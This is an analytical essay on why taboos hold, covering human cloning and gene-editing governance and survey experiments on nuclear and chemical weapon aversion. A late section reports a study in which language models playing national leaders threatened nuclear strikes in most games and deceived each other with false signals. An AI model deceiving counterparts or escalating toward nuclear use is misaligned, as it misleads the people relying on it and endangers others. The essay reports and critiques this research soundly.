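Cloning a person would give no army an advantage, and campaigners hardly had to persuade anyone that it was wrong. Governments condemned it within days of learning that it might be possible. Nearly all of them wanted it banned, but they then spent years failing to agree on a treaty. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to a taboo.

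To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and start it dividing with an electric shock. In reproductive cloning, someone then places the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then destroy it to collect stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. A government can therefore set a clear limit either at making the embryo or at implanting it. But a limit at implantation does not satisfy people who believe that human life begins at fertilization, because they regard research cloning as reproductive too (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

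### Condemnation after Dolly

In February 1997, news leaked that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. The law professor Henry Greely recalls that governments rushed to ban human cloning, which nobody had yet tried (Greely 2020, *Human reproductive cloning*). President Clinton called it "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator soon announced that it would not license any treatment using the technique, according to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*.

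Many people had opinions about human cloning long before Dolly. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned in *The Atlantic* in 1971 that society was moving toward "the clonal man", though he later favored cloning people, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys, and then us?*. Novelists had been imagining armies of look-alikes for even longer.

International organizations moved almost as quickly. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome that described reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that bans any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead". The protocol is binding, but only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it when Langlois wrote.

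In November 2001 an anti-abortion group, the Pro-Life Alliance, persuaded a British court that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, which left reproductive cloning legal by accident. Because hardly anyone opposed a ban, Parliament was able to make reproductive cloning a crime within three weeks.

Some people ignored the condemnation. Richard Seed, an American physicist, promised to clone a human, as did two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos. The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid and ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the US Food and Drug Administration stopped them. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. Clonaid never let anyone test the children, and few people believed its claims.

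### The United Nations talks

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Negotiators began meeting in February 2002 and soon split over whether to ban research cloning too. By autumn 2003, 45 countries, including the United States, Italy and Spain, were sponsoring a resolution for a ban on all human cloning. Another 14, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, wanted a treaty that would let each country set its own rules on research cloning. The American delegate rejected a ban on cloned babies that would still allow scientists to make cloned embryos "for immediate destruction", according to the campaign group C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*.

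That November, Iran, speaking for the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The General Assembly returned to the subject after one year instead, but by then the negotiators had given up on a treaty and begun drafting a nonbinding declaration.

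The final text asks governments to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" or with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that governments need to ban only the kinds that are. One diplomat called the ambiguity intentional (McCook, *UN bans reproductive cloning*). The General Assembly adopted the declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. President George W. Bush said the world had spoken clearly against human cloning (The Washington Times, 2005). Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands immediately rejected the declaration and promised to continue research cloning (Associated Press, *U.N. Divided*, 2005).

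The vote is a poor guide to what governments thought of cloning babies. Canada and Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration. Singapore's delegate said everyone agreed that reproductive cloning was "an abhorrent prospect", and the British and French delegates said much the same while voting no (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). When Belgium proposed quoting UNESCO's 1997 sentence against reproductive cloning in the preamble, 47 delegations voted against the proposal, presumably because the sentence mentioned only reproductive cloning.

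The campaign against landmines had succeeded by basing a ban on rules that every army claimed to follow. Supporters of a total cloning ban tried to base theirs on the protection of embryos, on which countries disagreed deeply. This shifted the debate from cloned babies, which almost everyone opposed, to abortion and stem cells.

UNESCO tried again in 2008, when a working group of its independent bioethics experts recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. The group asked only for more dialogue in 2009, then recommended a treaty again in 2010. The committee of government representatives feared a repeat of the earlier quarrel. Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, now considered one premature. In 2011 some of the experts wanted to vote, but their chairman insisted on consensus, and UNESCO dropped the subject without a decision. Its experts called for a binding ban again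 in 2015, and the government representatives were more receptive, but UNESCO did not start drafting one.

### Where cloning is illegal

In 2007, a United Nations University report counted about 50 UN members with laws against human cloning and 140 without, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives a similar early figure, 46. Later estimates are about 70, so most countries probably still have no specific ban. These counts are rough because a country without a cloning law may still control fertility clinics through licenses, and a law written for the method used to clone Dolly may not cover newer ones. Some bans are recent, such as the crime of implanting cloned or gene-edited human embryos, which China added to its criminal code in 2021.

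The United States pressed harder than any other country for a worldwide ban, but it has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, because its members disagreed about research cloning, as the diplomats did. More than a dozen states have their own bans, and the FDA says nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

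### Why nobody has cloned a child

Lin (2026) notes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that there is still no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Greely finds it even more surprising that people stopped announcing plans to try. Most of the announcements came between 1997 and 2004, when nobody could clone even a human embryo that would survive in a dish. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon did that in 2013, after years of work that used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. A Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. By Greely's account, as of 2020 nobody had announced a new attempt to clone a baby.

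Revulsion is one possible reason. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President Bush's bioethics council, defended it in a 1997 essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He argued that some things horrify us for reasons we cannot fully put into words. Most people would distrust anyone who needed an argument against incest or cannibalism, and Kass thought the horror of cloning was likewise "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He also gave reasons that people can debate: a clone might grow up in the shadow of the person it copied, and parents who chose a child's entire genome would be manufacturing a child rather than having one.

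Critics answered that disgust has a bad record as a moral guide. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people have felt disgust toward Jews, interracial couples and gay people, and have used it to justify mistreating them. Kass admitted that repugnance is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. An awkward example for him is in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. He opposed it in the early 1970s, but much of the public came to accept it after healthy babies were born.

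Public revulsion at human cloning has lasted. In Gallup's polls, 7 percent of Americans called it morally acceptable in 2001, and about 12 percent did two decades later. Acceptance of polygamy started equally low and roughly tripled. But disgust cannot fully explain why there is no confirmed human clone, because a single willing clinic would be enough to produce one, and the Raëlians plainly felt no disgust.

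Professional disapproval helps explain why people like the Raëlians failed. Cloning takes skilled embryologists and a large supply of eggs, and the people with those skills would risk their careers. Before the UN talks in autumn 2003, 63 national science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning but not on research cloning, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. According to *Human cloning as reproductive means in future*, the bodies that define assisted reproduction exclude cloning from the definition. Scientists who clone animals told Discover that they had never intended to copy a person. Mitalipov produced cloned human embryos but did not try to start a pregnancy with them.

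Mitalipov would also have had good medical reasons not to try. The Chinese team put 79 cloned macaque embryos into 21 surrogate mothers, which led to six pregnancies and two live births (Gulf News, *How afraid of human cloning should we be?*). Both survivors were copies of a fetus. The macaques the team cloned from adult cells lived only a few hours, GEN reported, and an adult who wanted a copy of himself would have to use adult cells.

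This has changed little since. Live birth rates for most cloned mammals are between 1 and 3 percent, according to *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper on cloning monkeys. National Geographic reports in *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* that the Japanese biologist Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues, who have cloned mice for 20 years, needed more than 30,000 attempts to produce about 1,200 animals.

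Low success rates did not stop the pioneers of IVF, though. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's notebooks record 112 embryo transfers before 1979 and only two live births, a rate no better than that of the macaques. But most IVF embryos failed to implant, while clones are often miscarried late or born with fatal defects. A doctor who tried human cloning would have to expect dead and damaged babies, and this is the one objection that people on both sides of the ethical debate accept.

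Biology explains well why competent scientists have held back, but not why the boasting stopped, because Seed, Zavos and the Raëlians made their announcements when success was much less likely than it is now. Greely reports that by 2008 people had stopped listening to Zavos. Perhaps the public had tired of the promises made from 1997 to 2004, which would have made cloning less attractive to publicity seekers.

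The remaining explanation is that few people want a clone. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm and have a healthy child with far less risk. *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For*, an article in The Scientist by a physician and a bioethicist, questions whether cloning meets any medical need. Companies legally clone pets, horses and cattle and stay in business, but the market is small. Greely is not fully convinced by this explanation, because there are still grieving parents and more eccentric billionaires than there used to be.

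Starting in 2006, scientists learned to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells without using eggs or embryos, and demand for research cloning fell. The new method gave most laboratories a reason to stop working on human cloning, and it probably meant that fewer people learned the skills needed for reproductive cloning.

Even some of the people Greely had in mind now want cloned cells more than a copy of themselves. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy entrepreneur who hopes to live indefinitely, said he had cloned himself "as a newborn", when he had actually made a line of stem cells in a dish (Landymore 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*). Johnson evidently thought the word "clone" would attract attention without ruining him. By contrast, when *MIT Technology Review* reported that the founder of R3 Bio, an American startup, had promoted "body replacement cloning",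 the company called any allegation that it intended to make human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals. It would have had less reason to be so emphatic if it thought human cloning was merely impractical.

High failure rates and weak demand are probably enough to explain why no respectable clinic has tried to clone a person. Revulsion and professional penalties better explain why scientists consider the question settled, and why the people most eager to clone someone could not hire anyone able to do it. All four have discouraged cloning since 1997, so cloning alone cannot show how strong the taboo is. Heritable gene editing is a better test, because it met similar disapproval but is technically easier and more people want it.

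### Heritable gene editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, revealed that he had edited embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born a few months later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect a child from infection.

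Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, including more than a hundred Chinese colleagues who signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. His university fired him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. Greely suggests that the sentence may have deterred some ambitious imitators, or at least made them more careful about where they work. China then amended its criminal code to cover both gene editing and cloning. He Jiankui nevertheless returned to research after his release in 2022 and publicly defended what he had done.

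Before 2018 most scientists had said that editing a baby would be irresponsible, so professional disapproval was not enough to stop He Jiankui. He succeeded where the cloners failed partly because he had willing parents and because an edited embryo starts as an ordinary IVF embryo, which has a reasonable chance of developing normally. This suggests that if cloning had been as easy and as attractive as editing, someone would probably have tried it by now.

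A survey of 106 countries found that 96 had policies relevant to editing human embryos (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos*, 2021). Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Some governments were slow to pass specific laws, however. In 2000, Japan made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo, but its parliament did not pass a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies until July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

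In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Preventive said it would not try to produce a child unless research showed the method was safe. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

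A moratorium is a weaker demand than the permanent ban most governments wanted for cloning, and it leaves open the possibility that editing might become acceptable. The companies also talk about safety and preventing disease, as IVF doctors did, and avoid talking about designer babies. No comparable group of investors has openly backed reproductive cloning, most likely because it doesn't offer parents who carry a serious genetic disease the same prospect of a healthy child that editing does.

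### Other technologies people left alone

The research group AI Impacts looked for more general reasons why people hold back from valuable technologies. Its summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, covers three cases. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive. And researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers to test a COVID vaccine until several vaccines had won approval, though earlier trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

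AI Impacts concluded that social norms restrain people most when enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of its regulator would be fined and would also lose its standing in medicine. Regulators are cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young and small, and the biologists who later warned against building "mirror life" also tried to use that influence. Holding a technology back can also keep it unattractive, since nobody learns to make it cheaper or safer.

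Most of this fits cloning, since experts agreed early, regulators had no reason to take a risk, and clinics cannot learn to clone people safely without attempts that nearly everyone considers unethical. But the geoengineering case shows that a research taboo can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years.

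In its study, AI Impacts was most unsure about who had really been tempted. A technology might be worth trillions to society even if no single company could collect much of the money, and a taboo would not be needed to explain the lack of interest. The temptation to clone humans was smaller still, so the absence of clones is weak evidence about whether a norm could hold back something that companies badly wanted. AI Impacts did the study to learn about AI, and it doubted that a research taboo would work as well in a field that already employed so many people.

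### What the campaigns and declarations added

Fiction, religion and ordinary ideas about family had prepared people to reject human cloning, so campaigners did not create the aversion to it. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm was close to internalized before anyone had organized to spread it. The most active campaigners were opponents of abortion, and at the UN they mainly prevented a narrower treaty that nearly every government could have accepted.

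No worldwide treaty bans human cloning, so a treaty cannot explain the worldwide restraint. National rules had some effect, as when the FDA closed Clonaid's laboratory. But Greely points out that the laws changed little in the two decades before 2020 and that many countries never banned cloning. A determined cloner could have moved to one of those countries, as Clonaid did when it went to the Bahamas.

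The declarations mostly recorded what people already believed. UNESCO's 1997 declaration did not stop Clonaid from announcing five years later that it had cloned a baby, Eve, and Clonaid had made its last big claims before the UN adopted its declaration in 2005. Any doctor tempted to try cloning could at least see from UNESCO's declaration that governments agreed in opposing it. The UN declaration made their disagreements public, and cloning's opponents were probably worse off for having insisted on a vote.

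If cloning ever becomes about as safe as IVF, the safety objection that everyone shares will disappear, and opponents will have to rely on arguments like Kass's. The history of IVF suggests that those arguments would become much less persuasive once people had met a few healthy cloned children.

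## Experiments on how strong weapon taboos are, 2013 to 2026

It is usually hard to tell from history whether people avoided a weapon or technology because of a taboo or for other reasons, such as a shortage of good nuclear targets in the Korean War or the dangers of cloning. Researchers can't go back and change those conditions to see what people would have done. Since 2013, political scientists have tried to get around this problem with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario to find out what changes their answers.

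To test a taboo, a researcher asks people whether they approve of a military strike that the government is considering. Some read that it would use a nuclear weapon, and others that it would use ordinary bombs with the same chance of success and the same number of deaths. The researcher assigns the versions at random, so if the groups are large enough, a clear difference in approval must come from the weapon. The researcher then makes the nuclear strike more likely to succeed than the alternative. People who merely prefer ordinary bombs should start to switch to the nuclear strike, while people who hold a taboo should mostly still reject it.

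### Syria and Iran

Press, Sagan and Valentino ran the best-known early test, reported in *Atomic Aversion*. Americans read that al Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of working, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. The share rose to about 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 percent, and to just over half when it fell to 45 percent.

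Press and colleagues concluded that public attitudes depended mostly on military usefulness. Still, nearly half of the respondents chose a conventional strike that would probably fail over a nuclear one that would probably work, even though failure could leave terrorists with a bomb. Some of them may have held a taboo, but the most common worry was self-interested, that an American nuclear strike would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States.

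In 2015 Sagan and Valentino tried a harsher scenario, modeled on President Truman's choice at the end of the Second World War. Iran attacks an American ship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56 percent of Americans preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent did when it would kill two million. In each case, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president dropped it. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, took the results as a warning to anyone who expected the public to restrain President Trump, who had just threatened North Korea with "fire and fury".

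Another group in the Iran experiment read that ordinary bombs would kill the same 100,000 people in Mashhad, and about two-thirds of them preferred the bombing to the invasion. This comparison is the experiment's best test of the nuclear taboo, because only the weapon differs. Some people evidently objected to the nuclear bomb itself, but not many. The larger finding was how readily Americans would kill foreign civilians to save their own soldiers, which concerns a different norm, the rule against attacking civilians.

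Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in 2020 with their own version of the Iran scenario. They found that Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing fell when people had the laws of war in mind. In a later article with a colleague, they argued that such surveys can prime people to accept war crimes by presenting the destruction of a city as a normal option. Carpenter also points out that 83 percent of Americans think using nuclear weapons violates international law, a share that has held steady since 2017.

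Sagan and Valentino's results are compatible with Carpenter's, because people can believe that an act is illegal and still choose it when the only alternative is the death of 20,000 Americans. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog describe a similar tension in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, where Western publics support nuclear strikes in some surveys and the abolition of nuclear arsenals in others. These people seem to hold a norm against nuclear weapons that is weaker under pressure than a taboo should be.

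Another criticism is that invented wars lack real political stakes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) therefore ran an experiment before the 2016 election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Using real politics makes an experiment more realistic but harder to interpret, because people may be reacting to the candidate rather than the weapon.

Several other researchers have used Sagan and Valentino's scenario or ones like it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments that began in 2019 with variations on the Iran war scenario. Answers depended heavily on the context and on the person answering. Schwartz (2024) asked people in the United States and India about nuclear strikes by their own government and by friendly ones. Support for strikes by friendly governments ranged from 37 to 54 percent and was no lower than support for strikes by their own, as Schwartz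 reported in Lawfare.

Schwartz's finding is some evidence against T. V. Paul's theory that governments refrain from using nuclear weapons to protect their reputations, since a country whose friends would largely approve would do less damage to its reputation. But none of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons. The surveys also covered only two countries, both nuclear-armed, and opinion in countries without nuclear weapons may well be more hostile to their use.

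### Gas compared with the bomb

In 2023 the political scientist Michal Smetana and colleagues published a direct comparison of the taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons. They told 2,350 Americans and Britons about a hypothetical war in which their countries had invaded North Korea and were advancing slowly with heavy losses. Air strikes had already destroyed the North's nuclear and chemical weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. The allied commander then proposed a conventional, chemical or nuclear attack on the North Korean army.

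Respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive than chemical weapons and less able to spare civilians, yet they disapproved more of the chemical attack. In a second survey, people associated gas with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries, which may explain the difference. These associations fit Richard Price's argument about gas and "civilized" states. Official policy may also matter, since Britain and the United States have renounced chemical weapons entirely but openly say they might use nuclear ones.

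Some people who say they oppose chemical weapons privately favor using them. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, measured this with list experiments, which let people reveal an embarrassing opinion without admitting to it. Half the respondents see a few unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same statements plus one in favor of using chemical weapons. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3. Then about 30 percent favor using chemical weapons. If only 15 percent say so when asked directly, about another 15 percent are hiding their opinion.

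Blair and colleagues found in three such experiments that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misreported their views on chemical weapons when asked directly, so ordinary polls probably overstate how many people sincerely hold the taboo. The polls may still measure the stigma fairly well, since people have no reason to hide an opinion unless they expect others to disapprove of it.

### Six weapons in one experiment

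Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared six kinds of weapon at once. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through Prolific, an online survey company, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents volunteered to take surveys, so they were not a random sample of the country. They read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the American military might strike a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

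Each respondent then saw ten pairs of possible strikes with randomly varied features. The factory was Chinese or Russian, and the weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. The chance of success was 65 or 95 percent, and the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated each strike from 1 for strong disapproval to 5 for strong approval, then chose one from each pair. This produced 20,920 observations.

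Because the features varied independently, Allison and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed approval while the others stayed the same.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
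| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

On average, people disliked a fairly restrained nuclear strike that would almost certainly work more than a very bloody conventional one that might well fail. A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success scores about 2.84 if it kills "some" people and 2.27 if it kills "a massive amount of" people. A nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success that kills only "some" people scores 2.11. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with the better odds and a non-nuclear strike with the worse odds, they chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time.

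The table shows that switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". Yet Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and more respondents rated casualties as very important (71.4 percent) than said the same of the weapon (57.6 percent). People may not realize how strongly they react to the word "nuclear".

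Respondents also may not have believed the death tolls they read. Reading of a massive toll lowered approval by about 0.72 points for a conventional strike but only about 0.30 for a nuclear one. Allison and colleagues suggest that people already associate nuclear weapons with mass death, so telling them about it adds little. If so, many respondents probably imagined a huge toll even when they read "some", and part of what looks like a taboo on the weapon is an objection to the deaths they imagined. Approval of nuclear strikes also started so low that it had less room to fall.

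Fear of a counterattack does not seem to explain the ranking. About 87 percent of respondents expected China to hit back hard after a conventional strike, and nearly the same share expected it after a chemical one. They thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack but were fairly willing to use them. However, Allison and colleagues did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, and people could reasonably have feared a nuclear reply much more than a conventional one.

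That fear may help explain why nuclear weapons came last here, while Smetana's respondents disliked gas more. China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike North Korea in Smetana's scenario. Allison and colleagues also point out that they did not remind people of the link between gas and rogue states.

The results for cluster munitions are discouraging for the campaign behind the 2008 treaty. More than two-thirds of the respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. The United States never joined the treaty, and the stigma does not seem to have spread far among Americans.

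### Why the result differs from 2013

Allison and colleagues offer several reasons why they found more aversion to nuclear weapons than Press and colleagues did. Their respondents saw many alternatives to a nuclear strike, whereas earlier surveys usually offered one or none. The enemy in their scenario had nuclear weapons, unlike al Qaeda, the enemy in Press and colleagues' survey. And because the chance of success varied across all the strikes, nuclear weapons were sometimes the less effective choice.

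The consequences of failure probably mattered at least as much. In the 2013 scenario, a failed strike would leave terrorists with a nuclear bomb, while in the newer one it would leave a factory standing in a war over someone else's natural resources. Allison and colleagues accept that people might care more about effectiveness if the stakes were much higher, for example after an attack on American territory.

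The two results are also closer when the odds of success are similar. When Press and colleagues gave the nuclear strike a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one 70 percent, about 39 percent of people chose the nuclear strike. When Allison and colleagues gave odds of 95 and 65 percent in the newer experiment, 24 percent did. In the 2013 experiment, support for the nuclear strike exceeded half only when the conventional strike was more likely to fail than to succeed, and the newer experiment tested no odds that low. Together the experiments suggest that most Americans will accept a moderately less effective weapon to avoid using a nuclear one, but that many will not when the alternative is likely to fail and the danger is close to home.

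### What changes people's minds

*Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) tested messages about the law, military effectiveness and precedent alongside strong arguments on the other side, because people in a real crisis would hear both. Most experiments on persuasion present one argument and measure its effect. Sagan and Valentino expected a message to work best if it told people something new, concerned something they cared about, and was still convincing alongside the counterargument.

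Most messages had small effects that a counterargument could reverse. The exception, Valentino explains in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, was the warning that using nuclear weapons might encourage other countries to use them against America or its allies. This warning reduced support for nuclear use the most, and it kept working after people heard the other side. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. The power of counterarguments helps reconcile these findings with Carpenter's, since a reminder of the law can lower support on its own but fail once someone argues that the law does not apply, as lawyers for a president who wanted to use the bomb would.

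Information about what the weapons do has a clearer effect. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* reports two experiments by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack reduced Americans' support for using nuclear weapons, on both moral and self-interested grounds. Koch and Wells nevertheless called the taboo fragile, "if it exists". If people's opposition depends on having just read about burns and radiation, they did not have a settled taboo beforehand.

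The war in Ukraine let researchers test whether years of official threats weaken a taboo. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Smetana and Onderco had asked a representative sample of Russians about nuclear use in a conflict with NATO (*From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, 2023). They ran another experiment after the invasion, by which time prominent Russians were calling for nuclear strikes. Peace Research Center Prague reports that overall approval of nuclear use had not changed significantly. Russians also disapproved at similar levels whether the imagined conflict was over Crimea or the Baltic states.

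Smetana and Onderco think talk of nuclear war may have made nuclear use seem more normal to Russians, while Russians grew more worried about NATO's retaliation. If these changes offset each other, the taboo weakened even though overall opinion stayed stable. But opinion would also have stayed stable if the threats had no effect on it. Russians may also be less candid in wartime, which a list experiment could help check.

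### From the public to the people who decide

Members of the public do not order nuclear strikes, so their answers matter only if officials think as they do or take public opinion into account. Officials seem to be more cautious than the public. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) ran similar experiments on the American public, before and after the invasion of Ukraine, and on a group of US military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or thought about them more, answered more like the officers and strategists.

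However, experts may be reluctant to use nuclear weapons without regarding their use as taboo. In early findings from a survey by Carpenter's laboratory, published by UMass Amherst, military-trained Americans were more likely than others to mention retaliation and the danger of undermining the norm of non-use, while the general public worried more about starvation, fire and radiation. The trained respondents' concerns are closer to Paul's prudent tradition than to horror at the weapon. These concerns would still make nuclear use less likely, but they might not restrain a leader who found a way to avoid retaliation.

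In *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues tested whether British members of Parliament and American and British government employees respond to public opinion. They varied how much public support a nuclear strike had in three hypothetical scenarios (described in Peace Research Center Prague, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*, 2025). In the first, Iran had used chemical weapons, and participants who read that the public favored a nuclear strike were significantly more likely to endorse one and to believe their own country would carry it out. In the second, a North Korean nuclear attack, public support influenced British officials but had no significant effect on American officials or members of Parliament. In the third, a conflict between India and Pakistan, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian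 public supported them.

These results fit Nixon's behavior in Vietnam, where he refrained from using nuclear weapons mainly because he expected an uproar. They also mean that an angry public could push officials toward nuclear use after an attack like the one in the Iran scenario. But the participants were not presidents or prime ministers, and endorsing a strike in a survey has no consequences. Leaders might also misread public opinion, or expect it to turn against them once pictures of the victims appeared.

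Surveys also cannot measure whether a taboo stops officials from proposing a nuclear strike, which may be its main effect. Senior American leaders never debated using nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, but survey respondents are given a nuclear strike as an option, along with an official estimate of how well it would work. High support in the Iran scenario is therefore better evidence about what the public would tolerate after a president had proposed a strike than about whether a president would propose one.

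### Language models in a nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as national leaders in 21 simulated crises over 329 turns. None of the three is still among the leading models. They produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Each game involved two fictional nuclear powers with arsenals roughly like those of the Cold War. Payne's companion essay, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives scarce resources, disputed territory and a crumbling alliance as examples of what such powers might fight over.

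The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the games. They also tried to deceive each other by signaling intentions they did not act on. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not stop them from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because threats are a normal part of deterrence. Eisenhower's government repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons but never used them. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) examines what such games can show, in response to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI systems. Unlike the survey experiments, Payne's simulation did not offer a choice between a nuclear weapon and a conventional one with the same effects, so it cannot show whether the models treated nuclear weapons as special or simply escalated with whatever they had.

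In a 2018 study of records from Cold War war games, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that the American officials who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They knew the games were not real, but they had careers and reputations to protect, and their colleagues were watching.

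## Violations, threats and treaty withdrawals, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, researchers have been able to study real violations as well as the imagined ones in survey experiments. A violation doesn't always destroy the taboo. Price, drawing on the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, argues that a norm can stay valid after a violation, depending on how the violator explains the act and how others respond. A driver who speeds and then lies to the police still treats the speed limit as a rule. The rule is more likely to weaken when drivers openly say the limit is too low and others start speeding too.

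### Sarin in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that Syria's government would cross a "red line" if it moved or used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. Obama prepared air strikes, but Britain's Parliament voted against joining them and Congress was reluctant. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country by June 2014.

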